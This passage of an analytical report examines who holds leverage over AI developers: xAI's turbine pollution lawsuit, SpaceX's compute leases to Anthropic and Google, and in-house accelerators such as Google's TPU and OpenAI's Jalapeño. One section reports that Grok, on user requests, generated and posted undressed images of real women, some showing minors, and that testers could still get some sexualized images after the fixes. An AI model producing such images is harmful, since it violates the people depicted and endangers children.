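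In March 2026 Mississippi permitted a permanent plant of 41 turbines with pollution controls. The permit did not cover the temporary turbines already running, whose number rose from 18 to 59 by June. In April the civil rights group NAACP sued under the Clean Air Act, which lets private citizens enforce pollution limits. Its expert calculated that 57 of the turbines could emit about 5,300 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, roughly five times as much as Memphis's airport. No court has ruled on that estimate.

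In May the NAACP asked the court to shut the turbines down immediately. xAI answered that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them, according to Cleanview, which tracks energy projects. A judge could therefore stop Colossus 2 faster than any lender or shareholder could, and unlike a supplier, a court would lose no revenue by doing so.

On June 15 the Justice Department sided with xAI, asking to join the case and have it dismissed on the grounds that the suit threatened national security. It relied on a military official's declaration that American forces use a version of Grok to select targets and that Colossus 2 and the Southaven data center run classified work. This fits Emerson's theory well, because by becoming a military supplier, xAI had made the federal government, which has authority over it, depend on its machines.

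In October Judge Debra Brown let the Justice Department join the NAACP's suit over xAI's turbines but ruled that the department could not end the case on its own, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). The department responded with a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that it does have that power, according to Moltzen's *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (2026). On October 30 the judge also rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss. She held that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's air pollution plan, rejecting the argument xAI had relied on to run them without permits. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) notes that she has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law. xAI has asked a federal appeals court to pause the case.

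Residents of Southaven have brought a separate suit over the plant's noise, and SpaceX has tried to buy hundreds of nearby homes, partly to quiet such complaints. Neither this suit nor the pollution suit has kept the company from expanding. Its capacity grew by 0.3 GW in the summer of 2026 while the pollution suit was pending, and Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, counted 3.6 GW under construction at SpaceX's sites in November. They found that SpaceX often identifies a power supply only after construction has begun. That gives opponents and regulators more to object to, but by the time a court rules, xAI may no longer need the temporary turbines, which it uses only until it finishes the permanent plant.

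The dispute concerns air pollution, and the Clean Air Act gives a judge no power over how xAI trains or tests Grok. But the dispute shows that the law can still be enforced against a developer that doesn't rent computing from a cloud provider, because a power plant is large, fixed in place and visible from the air.

### Who changed Grok after the image scandal

Around the start of January 2026, X users asked Grok to undress women in photographs, and it publicly posted the resulting pictures, some of which showed minors. The scandal tested many outside parties at once, because the harm was obvious and xAI could reduce it quickly.

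Governments acted most visibly. Regulators in India and Britain demanded explanations in the first week of January, and on January 9 X limited Grok's image generation in public replies to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the next two days. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation on January 12, and California's attorney general announced another on January 14. That day X announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people on X to put them in revealing clothes, even for subscribers. Malaysia and Indonesia restored access within weeks, after X promised further safeguards. The European Commission opened an investigation on January 26.

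Apple and Google could have penalized xAI faster than most regulators could. Three American senators asked them to remove X and Grok from their app stores, which would have stopped new users from installing the apps on almost every phone. Both companies left the apps available. They may still have pressed xAI in private, since they can reject an update or threaten removal without announcing it.

Investors did not withhold money from xAI over the scandal. The company announced its $20 billion share sale on January 6, in the middle of the scandal, and SpaceX bought it four weeks later. But the share buyers had presumably committed their money before the scandal, and SpaceX's decision was largely Musk's.

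Advertisers and payment companies do not appear to have made their business conditional on changes to Grok. Payment companies could have applied pressure once X restricted the feature to subscribers, because most people still using it on X had to pay. Advertisers could also have hurt X, but the company has since come to depend less on them. Advertising brought in $538 million in the third quarter of 2026, about 7 percent of the AI segment's revenue.

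The order of events suggests that governments did most to change Grok's behavior. X tightened its rules twice in the two weeks after regulators first intervened, and two countries made access depend on safeguards. Public anger and private warnings could also have contributed, and the timing alone doesn't show how much each factor mattered. Journalists who tested Grok after the changes could still get some sexualized images of real people from it.

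Disabling one image feature hurt xAI far less than losing access to a country or paying a large fine would have. It did not have to delay a model, give up compute or stop training. C in the earlier test was therefore small, so even moderate pressure was enough. Halting the training of a new Grok model would have hurt xAI far more, and it had no cloud provider that could enforce such a demand by switching off the machines.

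## SpaceX as landlord to Anthropic and Google

In May 2026, SpaceX began renting out clusters that xAI had built to avoid depending on a landlord. Anthropic was the first large tenant, and Google followed. Both sell models that compete with Grok. SpaceX runs the machines, so it is technically able to lock its tenants out.

### Why SpaceX had machines to spare

Anthropic urgently needed capacity that spring. Demand from software developers had exceeded its supply, so it had set strict usage caps and moved toward charging by use. On May 6 it announced that it would take all the capacity of Colossus 1 and lift some of the caps for paying subscribers, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026).

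xAI could spare the cluster because it had moved its training to Colossus 2, as The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* explained. SpaceX confirmed in its May prospectus that it was training Grok 5 there, in a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced. It presented the rental as a way to earn money from idle capacity, according to IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site.

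Bloomberg reported a less flattering reason in June. SpaceX had struggled with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers, according to a summary in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Both problems matter most in training, because chips that train one model together have to exchange results continually, and a slow link or a slower type of chip holds up all the others. When a finished model answers users, small groups of chips can handle different requests separately, so a mixed cluster loses much less performance. Colossus 1 may therefore have been worth more to Anthropic, which had more customers than it could serve, than to SpaceX, which was trying to train a larger Grok.

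These problems don't explain why SpaceX also rented out part of Colossus 2, for which money is the likelier motive. By June its agreements with Anthropic covered about 325,000 GPUs, roughly 105,000 more than Colossus 1 held. In November Musk told an investment conference that SpaceX was getting $50 billion a year in revenue from an investment of $35 billion, according to IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026). The rent SpaceX can charge has also made Grok's own use of the chips look expensive. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that Musk warned SpaceX engineers that wasting GPUs was a firing offense and sidelined internal projects such as Grok Imagine, the company's image generator.

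### How the terms changed

SpaceX disclosed on May 20 that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June. Either company could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the three-year total, which assumes that neither company ends the agreements early.

A week later Musk wrote on X that SpaceX had not committed to leasing Colossus for years. He called the deal a "180-day lease with 90-day notice mutual cancellation thereafter." SpaceX then amended its prospectus to add that neither side could give notice during the first three months, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. Three months plus 90 days' notice is about 180 days, so Musk was probably describing the shortest time the deal could last, although his wording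 literally implies at least 270 days.

Musk said that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. He promised Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp" but warned that SpaceX "might need it back at some point" if compute became very scarce.

The contracts' short term also helped SpaceX keep them private. Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked whether SpaceX had considered filing them. SpaceX replied on June 1 that it didn't have to, because its business was not substantially dependent on them. It said that either side could leave without penalty and that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers given the shortage." *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares this letter with the terms Anthropic published in the fall, which were much larger.

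In its October prospectus, Anthropic said it could spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX through 2029. It expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, probably in December. The two companies had amended their agreements several times since May, and neither could now give notice to end one agreement before January 2027 or another before March 2027. The notice period was still 90 days, so the first agreement could end in early April 2027 at the earliest and the second at the end of May.

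At June's price per chip, $3.1 billion a month would rent about 800,000 GPUs. That is more than half of the 1.44 million SpaceX planned to have by the end of 2026. The real number is probably lower, because newer chips cost more to rent.

Google pays SpaceX about $920 million a month under a contract that runs to June 2029, according to Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026). Google can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027. *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) reported in late November that Musk expected Google to take more capacity. SpaceX has little leverage over Google, which owns one of the world's largest fleets of AI chips and could absorb losing SpaceX's capacity, but Anthropic is much more exposed.

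### The right to "reclaim the compute"

Besides citing scarcity as a reason to take the machines back, Musk said that SpaceX reserves the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Microsoft, Oracle and Nvidia announced no comparable condition in their deals with OpenAI, so Musk came closer than any of them to making a developer's compute depend on safety.

It is unclear whether the contracts contain this right. SpaceX kept them out of its public filings, and the terms the two companies disclosed mention only the initial period and the 90 days' notice. Anthropic calls the initial periods "non-cancelable," which would be odd if SpaceX could take the machines back at any time on its own judgment. Anthropic's investors would also expect a warning if a competitor held such a right over so much of its compute. Musk may have meant an ordinary clause against harmful use, or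 the notice clause.

From early 2027 SpaceX will be able to end the agreements for any reason, so it will hardly need a special clause. But it will have to give 90 days' notice, which is a long time if a model is already causing serious harm.

The companies have not disclosed how they define harm or whether an outside party would judge it. If SpaceX holds the right, the company, which Musk controls, would presumably decide when to use it.

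If SpaceX instead published a safety standard requiring every tenant to pass certain tests before releasing a model, Anthropic could estimate C, the cost of meeting it, and decide whether to comply. Under Musk's condition, Anthropic can't estimate the cost of avoiding whatever he might come to regard as harm to humanity. It could best protect itself by staying on good terms with him, which would not necessarily make its models any safer. His condition also applies only after harm has happened, whereas a test before release might prevent it. However, a broad right could cover a danger that nobody had foreseen when writing a standard.

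Musk also has commercial reasons to find that Anthropic has done harm. The Next Web notes that he spent two years calling the company "Misanthropic." If SpaceX cut Anthropic off, Grok might win some of Anthropic's customers, and that gain would count toward G, the supplier's benefit from enforcing a condition. This makes the threat more credible than one from a landlord with no AI model of its own, but for a reason unrelated to safety. A standard that also applied to Grok would be harder to abuse. Musk is not known to have taken compute away from Grok over the January 2026 image scandal.

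Musk has reason to show restraint. In July he promised not to sabotage Anthropic, Begeek reported. SpaceX also rents compute to Google and to Reflection AI, a startup, and either might look for another supplier if SpaceX ended Anthropic's lease on what looked like a pretext.

### How much Anthropic and SpaceX depend on each other

Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Cape Fear Advisors found that $5.0 billion of this went to short-term compute from a provider Anthropic did not name. In the same quarter, SpaceX earned about $5.03 billion from a "Customer B." *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg identified this customer as Anthropic, citing a person familiar with the matter. The close match between the two figures suggests that SpaceX supplied nearly all the short-term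 compute, or about half of Anthropic's compute by cost.

Anthropic told investors that short-term compute costs "significantly more" than comparable compute under its long contracts, so SpaceX's share of the capacity was smaller than its share of the spending. If SpaceX's compute cost 50 percent more, SpaceX supplied about 40 percent of the capacity.

Anthropic's dependence on outside suppliers, measured by what it pays them, may still grow. At $3.1 billion a month, SpaceX would receive about $37 billion a year. Anthropic has promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined minimum payments that average about $34 billion a year, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

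The earlier test gives a rough idea of what SpaceX could demand. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about $5.65 billion a month. Suppose it lost 40 percent of its capacity, its revenue fell by the same proportion, and it had a gap of six months after the notice period before replacements arrived. The loss would be

0.4 × $5.65 billion × 6 = $13.6 billion

Anthropic would also stop paying SpaceX about $1.7 billion a month, which cuts the net loss to about $3.5 billion. Even then, accepting a safety measure that cost $2 billion would be better for Anthropic than losing the machines. The $3.5 billion doesn't include losses from customers who never came back.

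Anthropic could protect its sales by cutting research and training instead. These took about 60 percent of its compute spending in 2025. If that split still held, Anthropic could lose 40 percent of its capacity and still serve every customer by cutting research and training compute by two-thirds. L, its lost monthly income, would be small at first, but its next models would fall behind. A refusal by SpaceX might therefore slow the training of new models more than the use of existing ones, which is what a supplier worried about more dangerous models would want.

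SpaceX also depends heavily on Anthropic. Customer B's share of SpaceX's revenue rose from 19.5 percent in the second quarter to 34.5 percent in the third, which put Anthropic ahead of the US government. If SpaceX's other revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, the full rent would raise Anthropic's share to almost half. Udinmwen reports that Anthropic and Google together already supply more than half of SpaceX's revenue. SpaceX's AI business made its first profit in the third quarter and could easily return to a loss without these two customers.

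SpaceX's threat can be credible even when a large share of its revenue is at stake, because how soon another tenant would pay matters more. The notice period helps SpaceX as well as Anthropic, since SpaceX could look for a new tenant for three months while Anthropic continued to pay. If the search took four months, SpaceX would lose one month's rent, or $3.1 billion. If it took six, SpaceX would lose $9.3 billion. SpaceX could also use the machines for Grok, which would bring in no rent but might be worth something to Musk. Unlike Microsoft, which owns about a quarter of OpenAI, SpaceX has no known stake in Anthropic that would lose value in a dispute.

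SpaceX might still struggle to find a tenant for all the capacity, because few companies can spend $37 billion a year on rent. Google may want more compute, but it can also leave in 2027. SpaceX hopes to add about 10 GW that year, which it will have to fill with tenants or its own models.

The investor Chamath Palihapitiya thinks SpaceX has the stronger position. He argued on a podcast in November that if data center capacity became scarce, SpaceX could cancel Anthropic's contract and offer a new one at two to three times the price, and Anthropic would have almost no choice but to accept. IT之家 reports that he based this forecast on the midterm elections. He expects newly elected Democratic governors to end tax breaks for data centers and slow their construction, which would favor companies that already have machines running. In Texas, governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had campaigned for a pause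 on approving new data centers.

His argument holds for a modest price rise but not for the one he describes. Twice the full rent would be $6.2 billion a month, more than Anthropic's monthly revenue in the third quarter. Anthropic is growing quickly, but it would probably give up at least some of the machines rather than pay that much. Musk answered that the clause works in both directions, and that SpaceX's revenue would fall if compute became plentiful and cheap.

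Days later, reports said that Anthropic might stop renting from SpaceX after mid-2027. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026), Musk replied that SpaceX would be happy to have the compute back but that he thought the opposite might happen. A landlord that might lose its largest customer has reason to sound unconcerned, so his reply is weak evidence of what SpaceX expects.

Anthropic's own plans support the reports. It told investors that it would use new long-term capacity to replace the short-term compute it buys when demand is high. Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to give up the SpaceX machines first, because they are expensive and the contracts are easy to end. If so, SpaceX's leverage will be greatest for a few months in 2027, once it can give notice but before the replacement capacity arrives.

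### Many suppliers instead of ownership

Anthropic is trying to avoid depending on any one company by renting from many. Its purchase and lease obligations reached $900.9 billion in a filing of November 10, most of it for compute and supporting infrastructure, with payments stretching to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Its four largest disclosed agreements to buy computing services look like this:

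| Supplier | Commitment | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only after a serious breach that Google fails to remedy |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | On 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to remedy |
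| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | After a breach by Microsoft, or for any block of capacity it has not delivered |

If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. The Google minimum was $114.5 billion in the October prospectus, so it rose by almost $7 billion within about a week. Anthropic expects to buy another $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031.

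Anthropic has so many contracts that it would be unlikely to shut down if one supplier refused to serve it. Microsoft's minimum averages $6.7 billion a year, less than a fifth of the full SpaceX rent. But during a shortage, Amazon or Google probably could not replace 40 percent of Anthropic's capacity at short notice, even if they were on good terms with the company.

Forlini quotes Anthropic's warning that its largest suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, compete with it and could "prioritize their own compute needs." They may also learn about its business from its orders and use that knowledge to compete with it. But all three have invested in Anthropic and buy its models, which gives them a reason to keep supplying it. A supplier with both motives could continue to serve Anthropic but put it at a disadvantage by delivering late or giving its own teams the newest chips. It could do this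 without stating a condition, and Anthropic might be unable to prove the motive.

Several of the smaller suppliers have a different weakness, which is that they need outside financing before they can deliver. Nscale, the British developer, has promised only its best efforts to raise it. Most of Anthropic's commitment to Lambda, a cloud company, ends if Lambda fails to secure a lease on its site, and AMD's commitment also depends on financing conditions. In all, about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's obligations depend on such conditions or can be terminated. Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of this after September 2027, months after SpaceX can first give notice.

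Anthropic warned investors that if its suppliers lost their financing, capacity might arrive late, cost more or never arrive. A bank with no contract with Anthropic could deprive it of capacity by refusing to lend to Lambda. But such a bank, like OpenAI's lenders, would care mainly about repayment.

Larger companies can lower this risk by backing other companies' payments or lending them money. Google has promised conditional support to Fluidstack, which is developing data centers for Anthropic, if it stops paying its rent, according to Epoch AI. Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42 billion toward the rent on its chips. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the interest is added to the debt instead of falling due in cash. This saves Anthropic cash now but increases what it will owe Broadcom later. If Anthropic borrowed the full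 amount at once and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion.

Anthropic owns very little of the equipment it uses. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Anthropic will also rent the dedicated data centers in its Anthropic Direct program, though it will have more choice over what goes inside them.

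Anthropic's contracts for power run for up to 20 years, while its chip leases last about five. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes one 20-year lease for about 401 MW at a Kentucky campus, which the data center company TeraWulf will deliver in 2027 and 2028. Under the Direct program, Anthropic secures sites early and waits to commit to chips until it knows what it needs. It can then choose among chip designers each time it equips a building. OpenAI gave up that choice in Ohio when Nvidia became the exclusive supplier there. A landlord at such a site could still cause trouble, but Anthropic would not be renting its computing service from a direct competitor.

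None of the disclosed terms of these contracts concerns how Anthropic trains, tests or releases its models. The suppliers bargained over minimum payments, delivery dates and financing. Cloud companies' ordinary rules against harmful use presumably apply, but a supplier would normally need Anthropic's consent to add a safety requirement to a contract running to 2033 or 2036.

A fall in Anthropic's sales could give its suppliers another chance to demand concessions. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic must pay much of what it has committed whether or not it uses the machines, while many of its customers can cut their spending or leave with little or no notice. The $70.7 billion due in the year after September 2026 is slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that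 Anthropic plans for growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts so that it can still pay if demand disappoints. If sales fell below even that level, it would have to ask Amazon, Google or Microsoft to accept less or wait longer, and they could demand something in return. A safety requirement would cost Anthropic no cash upfront, but a supplier owed billions would probably ask for shares or better collateral first.

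## Google's TPU and OpenAI's Jalapeño: what an in-house chip replaces

xAI avoided the cloud companies by building its own data centers, but it still fills them with Nvidia's chips. A developer can go a stage further and design the chip as well. Google has used accelerators of its own, the TPUs, since 2015, and OpenAI unveiled its first, called Jalapeño, in June 2026. Nvidia can't withhold a chip that belongs to someone else. But the developer still has to find companies to make it, and for some stages of the work there are only one or two candidates.

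### The making of an accelerator

Engineers start with the architecture, deciding how many arithmetic units the chip will have, how data will reach them and which number formats it will support. A developer can do this itself because it knows exactly which calculations its models perform. The engineers then write the circuits in code and test them with design software. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens sell nearly all the design software for advanced chips.

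Physical design turns that code into a layout of billions of transistors and the wires between them. Most developers hire a specialist for this, usually Broadcom. The specialist also supplies circuit blocks it has used before, such as the parts that move data on and off the chip at high speed. The engineers then send the finished layout to the foundry, a step called tape-out. Correcting a mistake after tape-out can take months.

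The foundry prints the layout onto silicon wafers. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced accelerators. Outside China, only Samsung and Intel come close, and a layout drawn for TSMC's process needs extensive redesign before either could print it. All three print the finest layers with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. A packaging plant mounts the processor and memory on a shared base. Contract manufacturers then put the packages on boards and the boards in racks, and network switches connect the chips so that thousands can work on one model.

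| Stage | Main suppliers | Choices for a developer | Jalapeño's supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The developer, or a designer such as Nvidia or AMD | Several | OpenAI |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | Three | Not disclosed |
| Physical design | Broadcom, Marvell, MediaTek, a few smaller firms | A handful | Broadcom |
| Wafers | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | One at large scale, two with a redesign | TSMC |
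| Lithography machines | ASML | One | ASML, through TSMC |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Three | Probably Samsung |
| Packaging | TSMC, with Intel, ASE and Amkor behind it | A few | TSMC |
| Networking | Broadcom, Nvidia, Marvell | Several | Broadcom |
| Assembly | Celestica, Foxconn, Quanta and others | Many | Celestica |

An in-house chip replaces Nvidia, the supplier in the first row of the table. Nvidia also buys from most of the companies in the later rows, so a developer that leaves Nvidia competes with it for the same wafers and memory.

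### Google's chips and money

Google's first TPU could only run models that were already trained. The second generation, in 2017, could also train them. Google now trains its Gemini models on TPUs in data centers that it owns, and sells the models through its own cloud, search engine and phone software. Nvidia and outside cloud companies, which were suppliers in the earlier cases, could not interrupt a Gemini training run in those data centers.

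Investors have less hold over Google than over OpenAI or xAI, though more than they used to. Google's parent, Alphabet, long paid for its data centers out of its profits. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment, more than twice as much as a year earlier, while its operations brought in $42.3 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Spending exceeded cash from operations for the second quarter in a row. Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares, more than enough to cover the gap. Its plan for 2026 implies capital spending of about $195 billion to $205 billion for the year, including $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter.

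If every lender and share buyer refused to fund Alphabet, its operations could still pay for about 82 percent of what it spent in the third quarter, before dividends. Over the twelve months to September, its operations still brought in $19.7 billion more than it spent on property and equipment. Investors could therefore slow Google's expansion but couldn't stop it, whereas a similar refusal would leave OpenAI unable to pay for most of its planned data centers.

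Existing shareholders can't outvote management either. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold shares with ten votes each, which give them slightly more than half of all votes. A shareholder who objects to how Google tests Gemini can sell their shares or decline to buy new ones.

### Google's remaining suppliers

Broadcom has turned Google's architecture into working chips since the early TPUs, and in April 2026 Google extended the collaboration to 2031 (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI, Broadcom debut custom Jalapeño chip for AI inference*). On a September earnings call, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said the company plans to deliver tens of billions of dollars' worth of TPUs to Google every year for several years (Statementdog, *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*). Broadcom was then shipping the seventh generation, Ironwood, in high volume and had begun production shipments of a newer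 inference version, the TPU 8i.

Many TPUs now go to Anthropic. Tan expected Anthropic to deploy 1 GW of Ironwood in 2026, 5 GW of TPU 8i in 2027 and another 10 GW in 2028, which would make it Broadcom's largest customer for custom accelerators, ahead of Google. Broadcom earned about $12.2 billion selling such chips to six customers in the quarter that ended on August 2.

Google has tried to reduce its dependence on Broadcom by giving MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, a version called the TPU 8t. Tan told analysts that MediaTek had started earlier than Broadcom but had yet to ship. He had an incentive to make a competitor look slow, but if he was right, having a second physical designer doesn't let Google replace Broadcom quickly, and T, the time Google would need to find an alternative, is longer than the number of names in the table suggests.

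Alphabet's overall dependence on suppliers is large and long-lasting. By the end of September, it had made $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, for things including chips, servers and electricity, and signed $130.5 billion of data center and energy leases that had not yet started, according to its quarterly filing, as reported in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). These commitments tie Google to its suppliers but also make it a customer that few of them could lose without serious harm. Even so, Google has less computing capacity than it wants and rents some from SpaceX.

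Designing a chip also gave Google leverage over others. Alphabet's managers told investors in the summer that TPUs go first to Google's own work on frontier models, then to its other products and outside customers, according to a summary in Statementdog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. Anthropic is one of those customers, so its TPU supply comes after Gemini's. Google also backs other companies' debts on a scale close to Nvidia's support for the Ohio campus. The filing listed $98.5 billion of backstops and guarantees for their data centers and power equipment.

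### Jalapeño's route from design to first racks

On October 13, 2025, OpenAI and Broadcom announced that they would deploy 10 GW of OpenAI-designed accelerators, starting in the second half of 2026 and finishing by the end of 2029 (OpenAI, 2025). They had signed a term sheet, which is normally a preliminary agreement. RTÉ's *OpenAI taps Broadcom to build its first AI processor* pointed out that it wasn't clear how OpenAI would pay. The first chip was almost ready by then. It reached tape-out in November, according to *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, whose staff tested the chip in OpenAI's laboratory.

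OpenAI (2026) unveiled Jalapeño on June 24 and wrote that the chip had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which the company believed was the fastest development of any advanced custom chip. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months because they start from when the team was hired in mid-2024. Both figures can be right, since a new team needs time to decide what to build.

Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reported that OpenAI did the core design and Broadcom contributed its specific expertise. TSMC makes the chip on its 3-nanometer process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*. Celestica, a Canadian manufacturer, builds the boards and racks. Each rack of 128 Jalapeños sits beside a rack of ordinary AMD processors that coordinate the work. Broadcom's switches connect up to 16 of these pairs into a system of 2,048 Jalapeños. OpenAI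 therefore still buys parts for its in-house system from AMD, which also sells accelerators and would prefer to supply the whole system.

Jalapeño can't replace Nvidia's chips in training. OpenAI designed it for inference, and plans to keep buying from Nvidia and others for both kinds of work. Chips work faster when they store numbers with fewer digits, but a trained model tolerates the rounding better than one still in training. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*, which covers the August conference where OpenAI presented the details, gives Jalapeño's peak speed as 13.4 quadrillion operations a second with 4-bit numbers but only 3.4 quadrillion with 8-bit numbers, and suggests that the 4-bit format may not be precise enough for training.

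It is unclear whether OpenAI has started using the chip to serve customers. Tan said in September that Broadcom had shipped Jalapeño in the quarter that ended on August 2. But Shan and colleagues wrote on August 25 that it would be some time before OpenAI had anything beyond engineering samples, so the early shipments were probably samples or small test batches. The same day, OpenAI said in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) that it was still qualifying the chip for production and planned to begin deployment by the end of the year. By early December, no one had publicly confirmed that deployment had begun.

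Even if OpenAI meets that date, the first deployment will be small. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected only a limited number of systems in 2026. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI was gathering reliability data with data center partners through January and that its next goal was 100 megawatts, or 1 percent of the 10 GW plan. They also report that most of 2027's production would come at the end of that year. Tan expected OpenAI to deploy 1.3 GW in 2027 and more than 5 GW in 2028, including Jalapeño's successor. If those figures hold, about 3.7 GW would remain for 2029.

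### Measured results against Nvidia

OpenAI ran three openly available models on Jalapeño and compared the results with published figures for Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems. It used InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public benchmark, which measures how many tokens (pieces of text) a system processes. The first two result columns below are OpenAI's. The last is OpenAI's results per kilowatt multiplied by each chip's rated power.

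| Model | Nvidia system | Peak work per watt, Jalapeño vs. Nvidia | Time to complete a request, Nvidia vs. Jalapeño | Peak work per chip, Jalapeño vs. Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 1.9 times | 1.7 times | 1.1 times |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 1.7 times | 3.6 times | 0.8 times |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 1.5 times | 3.4 times | 0.8 times |

On the two larger models, one Nvidia chip still did more work than one Jalapeño, but it is rated at 1,400 watts against Jalapeño's 700. Work per watt matters more to OpenAI because, according to Shan and colleagues, electricity at its data centers limits it more than money or floor space does. A chip that does 1.5 times as much work per megawatt therefore lets OpenAI serve 1.5 times as many requests from the same site.

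The results have some independent support. Shan and colleagues watched the tests run in OpenAI's laboratory and checked that the models answered a set of math problems as accurately as on Nvidia's chips. But OpenAI supplied the numbers, and the analysts didn't run the full set of tests. The benchmark also used single requests of about 8,000 tokens with answers of about 1,000. AI agents, which work through many steps and keep returning to a long record of what they have done, put more strain on the memory and network. OpenAI had not published results for agent work.

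The GB200 and GB300 were also the wrong chips to compare with Jalapeño, because Nvidia had begun shipping its next generation, Vera Rubin, which uses the same new type of memory as Jalapeño. Shan and colleagues found that Jalapeño still produced more output per megawatt than early Rubin results from July, and about the same output per dollar. The Rubin system had the advantage of a technique in which a small model guesses the next few words and the large model checks them, which typically cuts the cost of output by a factor of three to five. Jalapeño did not use it. However, Rubin's software was still immature, and Nvidia will have improved it by the time OpenAI has Jalapeños in large numbers.

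Tan, who sells the chip, claimed that Jalapeño could run frontier models at half the cost of a GPU. Shan and colleagues' comparison with Rubin doesn't yet support a saving that large. They attribute part of the cost advantage to Broadcom's margins, which are high but lower than the Nvidia margins OpenAI would otherwise pay.

### Amazon, Microsoft and Musk

Amazon has come closest to repeating Google's success. It bought the chip designer Annapurna Labs in 2015. Annapurna designs the Trainium chips, and TSMC manufactures them. They fill the New Carlisle campus in Indiana where Anthropic trains and runs its models. Unlike Jalapeño, Trainium handles training as well as inference. Amazon needed several generations of the chip to get this far, and the early ones attracted few large outside customers.

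Microsoft announced its first accelerator, Maia, in November 2023, but delays pushed the launch of the next generation, Maia 200, to January 2026. RTÉ, citing media reports, said in October 2025 that Microsoft's and Meta's chip programs had run late or failed to match Nvidia's performance. Shan and colleagues still thought in August 2026 that neither program had yet succeeded, even though both companies had started much earlier than OpenAI. Broadcom was more optimistic about Meta, and expected to begin production shipments of Meta's accelerator that autumn. Microsoft and Meta had plenty of money and access to TSMC, so their trouble suggests that designing a competitive chip is itself hard.

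Elon Musk's companies have the most ambitious plans but a mixed record. Tesla designs chips for its cars and robots. In July 2025 it agreed to pay Samsung $16.5 billion to manufacture a future chip, AI6, in Texas, and the next month it disbanded the team behind Dojo, its own training computer. Musk once expected AI6's predecessor, AI5, in 2025, but later said it would not be available in high volume until 2027. In November 2025 he told shareholders that Tesla would probably have to build a giant chip factory, which he called a terafab, because its suppliers could not make enough chips. Tesla would then be doing the foundry's work itself, which neither Google nor OpenAI has attempted. It would need ASML's machines and years of practice before most of its chips worked.

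Anthropic confirmed in August 2026 that it also wants to design chips, Axios reported. Anthropic already runs its models on accelerators from four companies, so it would gain less independence from its own chip than OpenAI does.

### Nvidia's weaker hold

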